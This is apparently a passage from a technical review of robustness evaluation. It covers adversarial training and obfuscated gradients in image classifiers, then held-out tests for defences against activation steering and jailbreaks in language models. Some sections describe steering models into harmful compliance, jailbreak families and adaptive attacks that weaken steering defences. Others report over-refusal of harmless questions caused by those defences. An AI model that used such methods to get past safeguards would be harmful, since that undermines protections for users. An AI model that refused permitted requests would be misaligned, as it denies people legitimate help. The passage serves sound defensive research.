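If adversarial training worked by removing sensitive directions, standard and adversarially trained networks should differ in which changes to an image they respond to. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) offers a way to measure this. Let J be the derivative of a network's activation with respect to the image. A small step along a unit vector v changes the activation by an amount whose square is proportional to vᵀJᵀJv. Averaging JᵀJ over many images gives a matrix G that summarises the network's sensitivity in every direction considered. To compare two groups of networks, the method subtracts one group's average G from the other's. The eigenvectors of the difference with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues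 are the directions in which the groups' sensitivities differ most.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani applied this to ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, either with standard training or with one of three forms of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES and MART). They considered 32 dimensions of smooth warping, in which parts of the picture shift slightly. They turned the directions of greatest difference between two groups of networks into actual warps, and applied them to images and networks that had not been used to choose them. For each network, they measured how far the warps lowered the score of the correct class relative to the others, then subtracted the effect of the warps expected to hurt the second group from the effect of those expected to hurt the first. The difference between the groups' average results was 0.99 for standard training against PGD, 1.22 against TRADES and 1.14 against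 MART. Between PGD and MART it was −0.01, so the method does not produce a difference for every pair of training methods.

The study has three controls. The first uses random warps from the same 32 dimensions, ranked by the same criterion, and the second uses warps to which both groups are sensitive. The third, a label permutation, shuffles which network belongs to which group and repeats the whole selection. This shows how large a difference the procedure produces when the groups mean nothing. The chosen warps had a larger effect than all three controls in each comparison of standard with adversarial training. The paper gives exact control values for a different comparison, between ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer: 1.10 for the chosen warps, 0.43 for random ones, 0.31 for the shared ones and 0.03 for the permuted labels. Random directions gave about 40% of the full effect, which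 a comparison with zero would not have shown.

The second control bears most directly on removal. If adversarial training reduced a network's sensitivity in every direction by the same factor, the warps that affect both groups strongly would also separate them well. They did worse, which suggests that adversarial training changes some directions more than others. The statistical support is weaker than it looks, because the ten splits behind each test reuse the same five adversarially trained networks per method. The study also tested smooth warps, whereas adversarial training used pixel noise. Finally, both robustness and removal would lower sensitivity in a direction, so the measurement can locate a change but cannot distinguish between these two causes.

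### Obfuscated gradients

So far we have assumed that attackers can find a sensitive direction if one exists. They usually look for one by following the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which gave its name to the training method above, takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Both fail if the gradient is uninformative, even when a successful perturbation is close by.

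Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this accounted for most of the defences they examined. Researchers already used the term gradient masking for a defence without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients obfuscated when the design of the defence makes this unavoidable, and they distinguish three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a usable derivative. If a defence rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, for example, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The gradient gives no sign that raising a pixel from 0.48 to 0.52 would change its rounded value from 0 to 1.
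- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the network or in the treatment of its input. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain of derivatives becomes so long that the result is too large or too small to use.

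An attacker can get around each type. They can run the rounding step as normal but compute the gradient as if it left the pixels unchanged. With a random defence, they can average the gradient over many draws. For the third type, they can use a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested new attacks on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke one of these partially and six completely, cutting accuracy for the six to between 0% and 9%. All the attacks stayed within the limits set in each defence's own paper. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

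Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
2. Attacks without access to the network (black-box attacks) do better than attacks with full access (white-box attacks).
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
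5. A larger budget does not increase success.

All five are signs that the attack's search has gone wrong. An attacker with full access to the model can always ignore that access and run the black-box attack, so properly run white-box attacks should never do worse. If there were no limit on changes to the pictures, the attacker could replace every one with the same grey square, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

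A failed gradient attack thus shows only that one search, from one or more starting points, did not succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack breaks the defence.

### Why passing the checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence with none of the signs as free of obfuscation, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add during adversarial training.

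Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4/255 of its range. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with one form of it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, below the network without noise. Against this averaged PGD attack, every variant tested, including some on a vision transformer, did worse than its noise-free baseline. The networks kept the robustness from adversarial training but lost the apparent gain from the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but say it may still miss some cases.

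Masking can also develop during training without any component designed to cause it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a short manuscript by Gomes (2022), reports on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against one-step FGSM attacks of size 16/255. The network correctly classified 71.0% of clean images and 88.5% of images altered by the same kind of attack, but its accuracy was 0% under PGD of the same size and 1% under a black-box attack. It had learned to resist only the attack used in training. Most of the five signs were absent, since the attack with many steps beat the one-step attack, the white-box attack beat the black-box attack, and the unlimited attack always succeeded. The only warning was that the one-step attack did worse with a larger budget. Gomes proposes also checking that accuracy does not drop sharply when a one-step attack is replaced with a stronger one.

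### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use a fixed set of varied attacks instead of choosing their own. The most common is AutoAttack, the standard tool of *RobustBench*, which is the reference benchmark for image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so obfuscated gradients are unlikely to explain much of a result obtained with AutoAttack, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). That paper also tests four budgets instead of the usual one, to show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget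 grows.

Even without a defence, the choice of attack can greatly change the result. Johnson and Rim attacked their undefended MNIST network with 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps and fooled it on 9.79% of images at the 10% budget, while AutoAttack fooled it on 28.01%. PGD alone would have made the network look much more robust than it was. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes robustness scores as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

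AutoAttack has not settled how to evaluate defences reliably. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also cites evidence that faulty gradients inflated the scores of defences that clean images with a diffusion model before classifying them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes complaints that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. A more basic limit is that AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot include the adaptive attacks that Carlini and colleagues ask for, which someone has to invent for each new defence.

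### Hiding a direction and removing it

Gradient masking and subspace removal can both produce a derivative near zero along a direction that used to matter, but they differ in what happens when someone pushes the network along it anyway. A small invented example makes the difference concrete. A classifier takes two numbers, a and b, both 0 at the start, and answers "yes" if its score exceeds 1. The correct answer is "no". The original score is 3a + b, and a gradient attack with a budget of 0.6 moves the input to about (0.57, 0.19), where the score is 1.9. Three defended versions respond differently to the same attacks:

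| Score used by the classifier | New gradient attack, budget 0.6 | Old perturbation (0.57, 0.19) | New gradient attack, budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden: 3 × (a rounded to a whole number) + b | Fails (0.6) | Succeeds (3.19) | Succeeds (1.2) |
| Removed: b alone | Fails (0.6) | Fails (0.19) | Succeeds (1.2) |
| Robust: 0.5a + 0.5b | Fails (0.42) | Fails (0.38) | Fails (0.85) |

After rounding, the gradient no longer reflects a, but a still affects the answer, so the perturbation computed on the original classifier still works. Dropping a from the score removes the vulnerability along with any useful information a contained. No perturbation within a budget of 0.6 can then succeed, and the removal is a valid defence if a was irrelevant to the task. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can use b instead. The third classifier still uses both numbers and withstands every perturbation up to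 1.2.

Tramèr and colleagues observed the hidden case in real networks. They measured how far an image had to move before a network changed its answer, and compared an undefended network with an adversarially trained one. In the adversarial direction, the undefended network's boundary was 1.64 away on average. Adversarial training increased the average gap between the two networks' boundaries in that direction from 0.32 to 0.63. Even if the trained network's boundary were farther away by the whole gap, a perturbation of length 2.27 would reach it, well within the maximum of 5 they allowed. The defence had damaged the gradient but left the boundary roughly where it was, so attacks computed on the undefended network still worked. This finding applies to the adversarial training of 2017, not to the PGD version that Athalye and colleagues tested a year later.

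Reusing old perturbations has since become a common check for masking, and Johnson and Rim applied it to their own defence. At a budget of 7.5% of the image's length, accuracy was 94.94% under a direct attack, 97.28% under perturbations computed on a second network trained in the same way, and 98.47% under perturbations computed on the undefended network. They reasonably take this ordering as a sign that the robustness does not come from masking, but a network that had merely stopped responding to the old directions would produce the same ordering. The old perturbations would fail because they lie in the removed subspace, and a direct attack would do better because it can search other directions. A transfer test can therefore expose a hidden direction, but it cannot distinguish a removed one from genuine robustness. To do that, the tester has to search again on the defended network, including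 the directions that training left unchanged.

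## What can tests on held-out concepts show?

A tester can check whether a defence generalises by steering the model towards concepts left out of training. Suppose defensive training uses vectors for London, Tokyo and 498 other concepts, and the model afterwards resists all 500. It may have learned to answer correctly under steering, or merely to ignore those 500 vectors. Testing it with a vector for Paris, which was not among them, helps to distinguish the two. If the Paris vector still steers the model, the defence was narrow. If it fails, the model has learned something that carries over to new concepts, though it may only have learned to ignore one direction that all the vectors share.

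The test means something only if the Paris vector worked before training, and some concept vectors barely do. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured steerability as the rate at which a model's preference for the intended answer grows with the steering strength. Across six models and 38 datasets, steerability was higher when the vector was long compared with the spread of the activations it came from. They express this as a signal-to-noise ratio,

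SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variances within the two sets of activations. The ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In simulated data, where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the concept's true direction, the same ratio closely tracked how well the vector matched it. A held-out vector may therefore fail simply because it is a poor estimate. To rule this out, the tester should first steer the untrained model with every held-out vector and report how well each one works.

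### 500 concepts for training, 121 for testing

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used held-out concepts to test whether models can learn to detect steering. They fine-tuned seven language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" and to name the injected concept. They also tested whether detecting an added vector helps a model resist its effect, which detection alone does not guarantee.

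The 500 training concepts came from 21 categories, including animals, emotions, professions and words in other languages. The steering strength α ranged from 0.5 to 16. In half of the detection examples, the experimenters added a concept vector and the model had to identify it. In a quarter, they added a vector while the question suggested a different concept (the mismatch condition). In an eighth, they added a random vector of the same length as the concept vectors, and the right answer was "no injection". In the last eighth, they added no vector. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities.

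The test used 121 other concepts: 10 objects, 15 abstract ideas, 15 verbs and adjectives, 16 specialised topics such as chess notation, and 65 words from 13 languages.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
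| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models reported an injection in the main set of clean trials. Gemma 2 9B also correctly rejected 94% of random vectors. When the question suggested the wrong concept, Gemma still identified the right one 89% of the time, but this fell to 70% when the surrounding text discussed another concept. Gemma's detection rate rose with injection strength, from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

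These results rule out simple memorisation of 500 vectors. They are weaker evidence that the detector works on unfamiliar kinds of concept, because the training set also contained objects, abstract ideas, verbs, adjectives, technical terms and foreign words. Two of the ten held-out objects, "bridge" and "statue", are also among the 152 neutral words whose average was used to compute every training vector, though each contributes very little to that average.

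### New concepts, familiar directions

In a second comparison, Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by several other methods, scaled them all to the same length as the originals, and measured how often the model detected them. They also measured each vector's cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Method | Cosine with the original vector | Detection |
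|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (used in training) | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference in geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
| Difference in cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Independent component | 0.287 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.241 | 9% |
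| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Every vector had the same length, so the model was not simply responding to large disturbances. The correlation between detection and cosine was above 0.9, and the paper concludes that the model had learned to recognise a range of directions rather than anomalies in general. But the correlation mostly reflects the gap between two groups. No method produced a cosine between 0.287 and 0.699, so detection could begin anywhere in that range.

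The 0% for random directions is also less informative than it looks, because the model had learned in training to answer "no injection" when it received a random vector. A detector trained without such examples might have reacted differently. The principal components were not part of training, but it isn't clear that the model should have detected them. A first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, here across 17 prompts about the same concept. For London, that direction could reflect whether a prompt asks for a definition or a short story. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that attackers could use such methods to evade detection, but the vectors would still have to steer the model, and this comparison measured only detection.

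A single direction shared by all concept vectors could account for a detector's success on new concepts. Write each concept vector as v = s + u, where s is the same for every concept and u is specific to one. Suppose that s makes up 40% of the squared length, and that the specific parts are perpendicular to s and to each other. A detector that measures only the component along s then picks up √0.4, or about 63%, of every vector's length, whether or not the concept was in training, so it would pass a test on any number of held-out concepts. It would also barely respond to random vectors, which in 4,096 dimensions have on average only 1/4096 of their squared length along s.

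The 40% figure is invented, but the Paris vector example gave reasons to expect a shared part. It also showed how a defence could pass a test on held-out concepts by removing that part.

A detector that responds only to s could not name the concept, but the best models named it about 70% of the time or more. Naming may not need a new ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that if someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer, the model's ability to produce the word "bread" is unsurprising. The "yes" could therefore come from the shared part and the name from the specific part.

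A model can also say "yes" without detecting anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, added concept vectors to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. They also asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The vectors made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 over 40 combinations of layer and strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's controls show that random vectors do not make their trained models say yes, but concept vectors still might. Asking those models a question whose answer is plainly no while a held-out vector is active would show whether they do.

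Hahami and colleagues avoid the problem of a general bias towards "yes" by showing the model ten sentences, adding a vector to the tokens of one, and asking which one it was. They trained models on this task and tested them on 50 held-out concepts. Accuracy for a one-billion-parameter Llama rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. This is better evidence that the model responds to the added vector, but it could still succeed by using a shared direction, s, and picking the sentence with the largest component along it.

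### Measuring the overlap

A tester can check how unfamiliar a held-out concept really is by reporting how much of its vector lies inside the span of the training vectors. In the earlier notation, with the columns of U now spanning the training vectors,

share inside the span = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The figure needs a baseline, because a large training set spans many dimensions. If 500 training vectors span 500 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 12% of its squared length in that span. A held-out concept with a share of 15% would be close to chance, whereas a share of 80% would mean that most of its vector lay in the span of the training vectors.

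The full span also gives every direction in it equal weight, including those that are only noise in the estimates, so it helps to repeat the calculation with only the few directions that account for most of the training vectors' squared length. In the invented example, the single direction s would contain 40% of every held-out vector's squared length and almost none of a random vector's. Checking only the largest cosine between the held-out vector and any one training vector could miss this, because that cosine would be 0.4, which corresponds to 16% of the squared length.

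The tester can check whether the defence's success depends on a concept's share. If the defence works equally well on concepts with low and high shares, it probably does not depend on the trained subspace. If only concepts with high shares fail to steer the model, subspace removal becomes more likely. The tester can also split each vector into parts inside and outside the span, scale both to the original length, and apply them separately. The outside part is informative only if it can still steer the untrained model.

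Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not report such shares for their 121 held-out concepts. The closest figures come from their comparison of methods. Squaring the cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the original vector, which is 49% for ridge regression and 8% for the first principal component. The 95.5% therefore describes new concepts whose vectors come from the training method, and cannot be extended to steering in general.

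High overlap is not always a flaw. If a tester samples thousands of concepts and nearly all their vectors lie almost entirely inside the span, a defence that covers the span also covers those vectors. That supports a claim about difference-in-means vectors, though an attacker could compute vectors another way.

An average over held-out concepts can also hide large differences between them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured detection for 500 concepts. The model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A linear model given only the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in detection. A defence could likewise block some kinds of concept completely and others hardly at all, so results for individual concepts are more useful than one overall rate.

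### Detection did not bring resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether five of their models could use detection to resist steering. They took 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and steered the model towards the wrong one. They computed the steering vectors separately for the original and detection-trained versions of each model, and scaled them to the same length. The steering success rate is the share of trials in which the model gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths from 4 to 32.

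It rose in every model after detection training. The smallest increase was 4.3 percentage points, for Qwen 2.5 7B (24.2% to 28.6%), and the largest was 25.4, for Gemma 2 9B (14.1% to 39.6%). In the other three models, it rose by 9.6 to 13.6 points. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the best detector, it rose from 21.2% to 34.8%.

As described earlier, the steering success rate counts garbled answers as failed attacks, so these figures may exaggerate the loss of resistance. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. For example, an original model might give 45 coherent answers out of 100, with 20 of them being the intended wrong answer. Its steering success rate would be 20%, but steering would have succeeded in 44% of its coherent answers. A trained model that gave 100 coherent answers, 40 of them wrong in the intended way,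 would have twice the steering success rate, even though steering succeeded in a slightly smaller share of its coherent answers, 40%. Comparing how many correct answers each version gives would show which copes better with steering.

Gemma's result has another possible cause. Detection training lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0% and on a broad knowledge test from 73.9% to 51.1%. A model that is less confident in correct facts may be easier to push towards wrong ones, regardless of what it has learned about steering.

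Fonseca Rivera and Africa also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. At the highest strength, the original model complied with 19% and the detection-trained version with 55%. Without steering, the rates were 1% and 23%. Steering therefore raised the trained version's rate by 32 points and the original's by 18, a difference of 14 points rather than 36. The researchers attribute the other 22 points to fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when that is not its purpose.

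Neither test provides evidence that detection made the models more resistant. But the models were never trained to answer an ordinary question correctly while steered, so we can't tell from these results whether a model could learn to do so.

### What to hold out

Testers can hold out more than concepts. The table ranks five options by how much the test differs from training, from least to most.

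| Held out | What training and test still share | Main alternative that a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Vectors, method and layer | The model has memorised the vectors |
| Concepts | Method and layer | The vectors share a direction |
| Layers | Method and often the concepts | The direction is similar at both layers |
| Construction methods | Concepts and layer | The new vectors are close to the old ones |
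| Attack families | The model and the behaviour under attack | Different attacks have similar effects inside the model |

New prompts show whether a result depends on particular questions. McKenzie and colleagues used 38 prompts to find 26 internal features linked to the self-correction described earlier. Switching the features off reduced successful self-correction by 27% on those prompts and by 30% to 45% on 20 new ones from five other subject areas. The result did not depend on the original questions, but this test does not show whether it holds for new concepts.

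Rewording the prompts used to build a vector is also worthwhile, because it can give a defender a new attack on an old concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, found that vectors built from different versions of the prompts point in clearly different directions but steer about equally well.

Held-out concepts should also play no part in decisions made during training. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps 100 concepts out of every stage of training, including that of the component that encodes concept descriptions, and uses 50 of them in its tests under attack. Hahami and colleagues, however, evaluated their models on the 50 held-out concepts after each pass through the training data and reported the best pass, so their figures may be slightly too high. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 50 concepts from outside the training set to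 choose between versions of each model, so their figures may also be slightly too high if any of those 50 were among the 121.

Hahami and colleagues compared training at a single layer with training at several. When they always added the vector at layer 3 during training, the small Llama's accuracy averaged 28.2% across the layers they tested. It averaged 60.6% when they varied the training layer among 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. However, they tested every third layer, so few, if any, of the test layers were new to the model trained on varied layers. The 28.2% is therefore the better guide to how well the skill transfers to new layers.

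A new construction method makes the test harder when its vectors differ more from the old ones. In the earlier comparison, switching from means to geometric medians hardly changed the direction, and detection stayed high, while switching to principal components changed the direction almost completely. McKenzie and colleagues made a more useful switch, steering first with directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many separate features) and then with contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia text. The model recovered in 3.8% of responses with the first kind and 3.6% with the second, which suggests that this modest resistance does not depend on how the experimenter finds the vector.

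Random vectors can also be used as training attacks, but what the model learned from them hardly carried over to concepts. Hahami and colleagues found that the small Llama reached only 14.9% on held-out concepts after training with random vectors, against 60.6% after training with concept vectors. Training only against random vectors therefore may not protect a model against steering.

### Unseen attack families

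An attack from a different family may not use a concept vector. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against six families of jailbreak, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. When the defences detect an attack, they steer the model's activations towards refusal without changing the prompt.

Chen and colleagues first trained AlphaSteer, an existing defence of this kind, on some of the families and tested it on all six. They used Mistral-7B, and a separate model scored how harmful its answers were from 0 to 100 (lower is better).

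| Families used in training | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training on GCG alone lowered the average score on the other five attack families from about 59 to 32. Training on all six lowered it to about 5, so roughly half of the possible protection carried over to unseen families. Adding AutoDAN to the training greatly lowered the score for AutoDAN itself but barely changed the rest. Chen and colleagues group AutoDAN with GPTFuzz and few-shot attacks because all three use long templates, yet training on AutoDAN lowered the scores of the other two by less than three points each. Testing only on new prompts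 from a known family would have made the model look much better protected than it was.

The paper's own defence uses no jailbreaks in training. It generates artificial attacks by perturbing the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, chosen so that the current defence corrects them poorly. It then learns to correct these perturbations while leaving harmless requests alone. On Mistral, the average score over all six families fell from 59.7 to 5.3, slightly better than AlphaSteer's 5.9 after training on all six. The average also fell on Llama-3-8B (14.9 to 4.0) and Qwen-2.5-7B (33.3 to 4.5).

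Some of this success could come from excessive refusal, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, seen or unseen. Chen and colleagues therefore counted refusals of harmless questions that sound risky. These rose from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral, from 7.4% to 16.6% on Llama and from 4.6% to 23.3% on Qwen. The four other defences they tested all led to more of these refusals, and with one of them Mistral refused 83.3% of such questions. Scores on mathematics and general reasoning barely changed. The defence is fairly selective, but increased caution may still explain part of its success on new attacks.

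An attacker who knew about the defence did better. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG directly against the defended Mistral, the attack's score rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when it was also optimised to find activations that the defence would correct poorly. The score without a defence was 63.3, so most of the protection held, but they ran this test on only one family and one model.

They also offer a measure of overlap between training and test. For each jailbreak family, they find the ten directions along which its activations vary most, and let P project onto them (here P keeps the subspace, unlike the removal matrix used earlier). For each artificial activation h they calculate

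‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖²

and average the 20 highest values. This coverage increased during training as the defence improved. When they left out the adversarial search, coverage stayed low and the defence improved less.

The pattern fits their explanation that good coverage protects against new families, though they say it isn't proof. The measure also has a weakness, because coverage would be perfect even if all 20 activations lay along just one of the ten directions. Projecting the real jailbreak activations onto the subspace spanned by the artificial ones would avoid this by measuring how much of the actual attack the training had reached, as the share defined above does for concept vectors.

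### Training for resistance to steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that resistance probably needs its own training objective, one that rewards correct answers even when a vector is added. Two studies from 2026 used related forms of training.

McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which an answer starts off topic, admits the mistake and then returns to the question. They trained only on the corrected part, so that the model would not learn to wander off topic. When steered, the fine-tuned model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed, so it had apparently learned only how a correction sounds. They did not steer the model during training, but suggest doing so as the next experiment.

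Steering a model towards one behaviour can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests, and *STR* (2026) tries to limit such side effects. It replaces part of the steered layer with a new component, trained to keep the intended effect and limit the others. The experimenters then fit new steering vectors to the altered model. They trained the component on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on three others. For one steering method, attack success on the unseen collections fell from about 42% to 14% on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and from about 35% to 13% on the 12-billion-parameter model. Training can therefore protect a particular behaviour against steering, even on new requests. But all the held-out data concerned that same behaviour, and STR deliberately leaves the model open to steering towards the intended behaviour, so the result does not show resistance to vectors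 for unseen concepts.

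## What do random and orthogonal directions control for?

Random directions are usually a much easier test for a defence to pass than held-out concept vectors, because most of them have little effect on a model's behaviour even without a defence. This is true even though random directions almost never resemble the training vectors, while held-out concept vectors can. Random directions are more useful as a control, to check whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size.

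### Specificity and robustness

In the bread example, the London vector made the undefended model bring up London in 80 of 100 answers. If random vectors of the same length never did so, the effect would be specific to the London direction. This control matters more when many kinds of disturbance could cause the behaviour. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked language models to list animals. The models tended to name several from one category, such as sea animals, before switching to another. Steering along certain directions made them switch more or less often. Switches tended to occur where the model gave its next item a low probability, so a vector that merely made the model less certain might also increase switching. Random vectors of the same length can measure that general effect. The decrease in switching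 is harder to attribute to general disturbance.

A random direction is a weak test of robustness because it hardly overlaps with any particular direction that matters. Its squared cosine with any given direction averages 1/d, as shown earlier, so for d = 4,096 the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random vector added at strength 4 therefore contains about as much of the London direction as the London vector does at strength 0.06. It would need a strength of about 256 to contain as much of that direction as the London vector does at strength 4.

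Drawing more random directions doesn't help much. The cosines roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/64, so even the best aligned of a million draws would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08. Both an undefended model and one that has merely stopped reading the London direction will usually pass such a test.

### What each control holds fixed

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. To get one, the experimenter draws each of the d coordinates from the same zero-mean normal distribution and divides the vector by its length. Multiplying this unit vector by ‖αv‖ gives a norm-matched random direction, which moves the activation as far as the concept vector αv does.

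A random vector may still overlap slightly with the target by chance. To rule this out, the experimenter takes a random unit vector r and removes its component along the unit vector v:

r⊥ = r − (v·r)v

The result is then rescaled to length ‖αv‖. For a subspace with basis U, the formula becomes r⊥ = r − UUᵀr. Removing one direction out of 4,096 shortens r by about 0.01% on average, so this control is almost the same as the previous one. The removal matters more for a large subspace, such as the span of several hundred training vectors.

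Isotropic directions also differ from concept vectors in how much activations vary along them. A concept vector is a difference between average activations, so it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. Most of an isotropic vector's length lies along directions in which they hardly vary. A concept vector could therefore have a different effect simply because it resembles ordinary variation in activations.

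Two further controls deal with this. One uses the principal components of activations on ordinary text, which lie along directions of high variation. The other uses random-pair differences, which copy the way a concept vector is built but leave out the concept. The experimenter draws n random pairs of prompts, xᵢ and xᵢ′, and averages the differences between their activations:

r = (1/n) × the sum of a(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ′) over all pairs

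If activations have covariance matrix C, which records how much they vary along each direction, the difference between a random pair has covariance 2C, and the average of n such differences has covariance 2C/n. Dividing by n typically makes the vector shorter, but both single and averaged differences still vary most along the directions in which the activations vary most.

| Control, scaled to the concept vector's length | What it shares with the concept vector | What still differs |
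|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Length | Covariance, construction and meaning |
| Random direction with the target removed | Length | The same, without any chance overlap |
| Principal component | Length and a direction of high variation | Construction, and often meaning |
| Random-pair difference | Length, covariance and construction | The shared concept |

Principal components can correspond to concepts, so they are not always a baseline without meaning. Random-pair differences may overlap with the concept vector much more than isotropic directions do, because they and the concept vector both tend to lie along directions of high variation. It is therefore more useful to remove the concept vector's component from random-pair differences than from isotropic directions.

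The usual control for ablation and patching is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This control doesn't match the size of the change, as in the MNIST experiment that removed seven directions.

### Matching the size of the perturbation

Within one layer of one model, matching norms is simple. Between layers or models, the same norm can mean very different disturbances. A vector of length 4 is 40% as long as an activation of length 10, but only 2% as long as one of length 200. The experimenter should therefore report the ratio

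ρ = ‖αv‖/‖h‖

where h is the activation before the addition. This ratio determines most of what the next layer receives, because a transformer layer rescales the residual stream before reading it. If v is perpendicular to h, adding αv turns the activation through an angle θ with tan θ = ρ, and the rescaling then cancels the change in length. A ratio of 0.04 turns the activation by about 2°, 0.58 by 30° and 2 by 63°. The residual stream itself stays longer, however, so whatever later layers add to it has relatively less weight.

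*Steerable by Design* sets the norms of its steering vectors with a strength parameter and tries 12 strengths. In its tests under attack, it uses each method at the strength that best balances expressing the concept with writing fluently. This makes sense for comparing steering methods at their best, and it allows for differences between models. A random control needs a different rule because a random vector has no intended effect to optimise. It should use the norm chosen for the concept vector, or preferably the whole range of norms. Otherwise, an experimenter could make the concept vector look special by giving it a more favourable strength.

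### Activation plateaus

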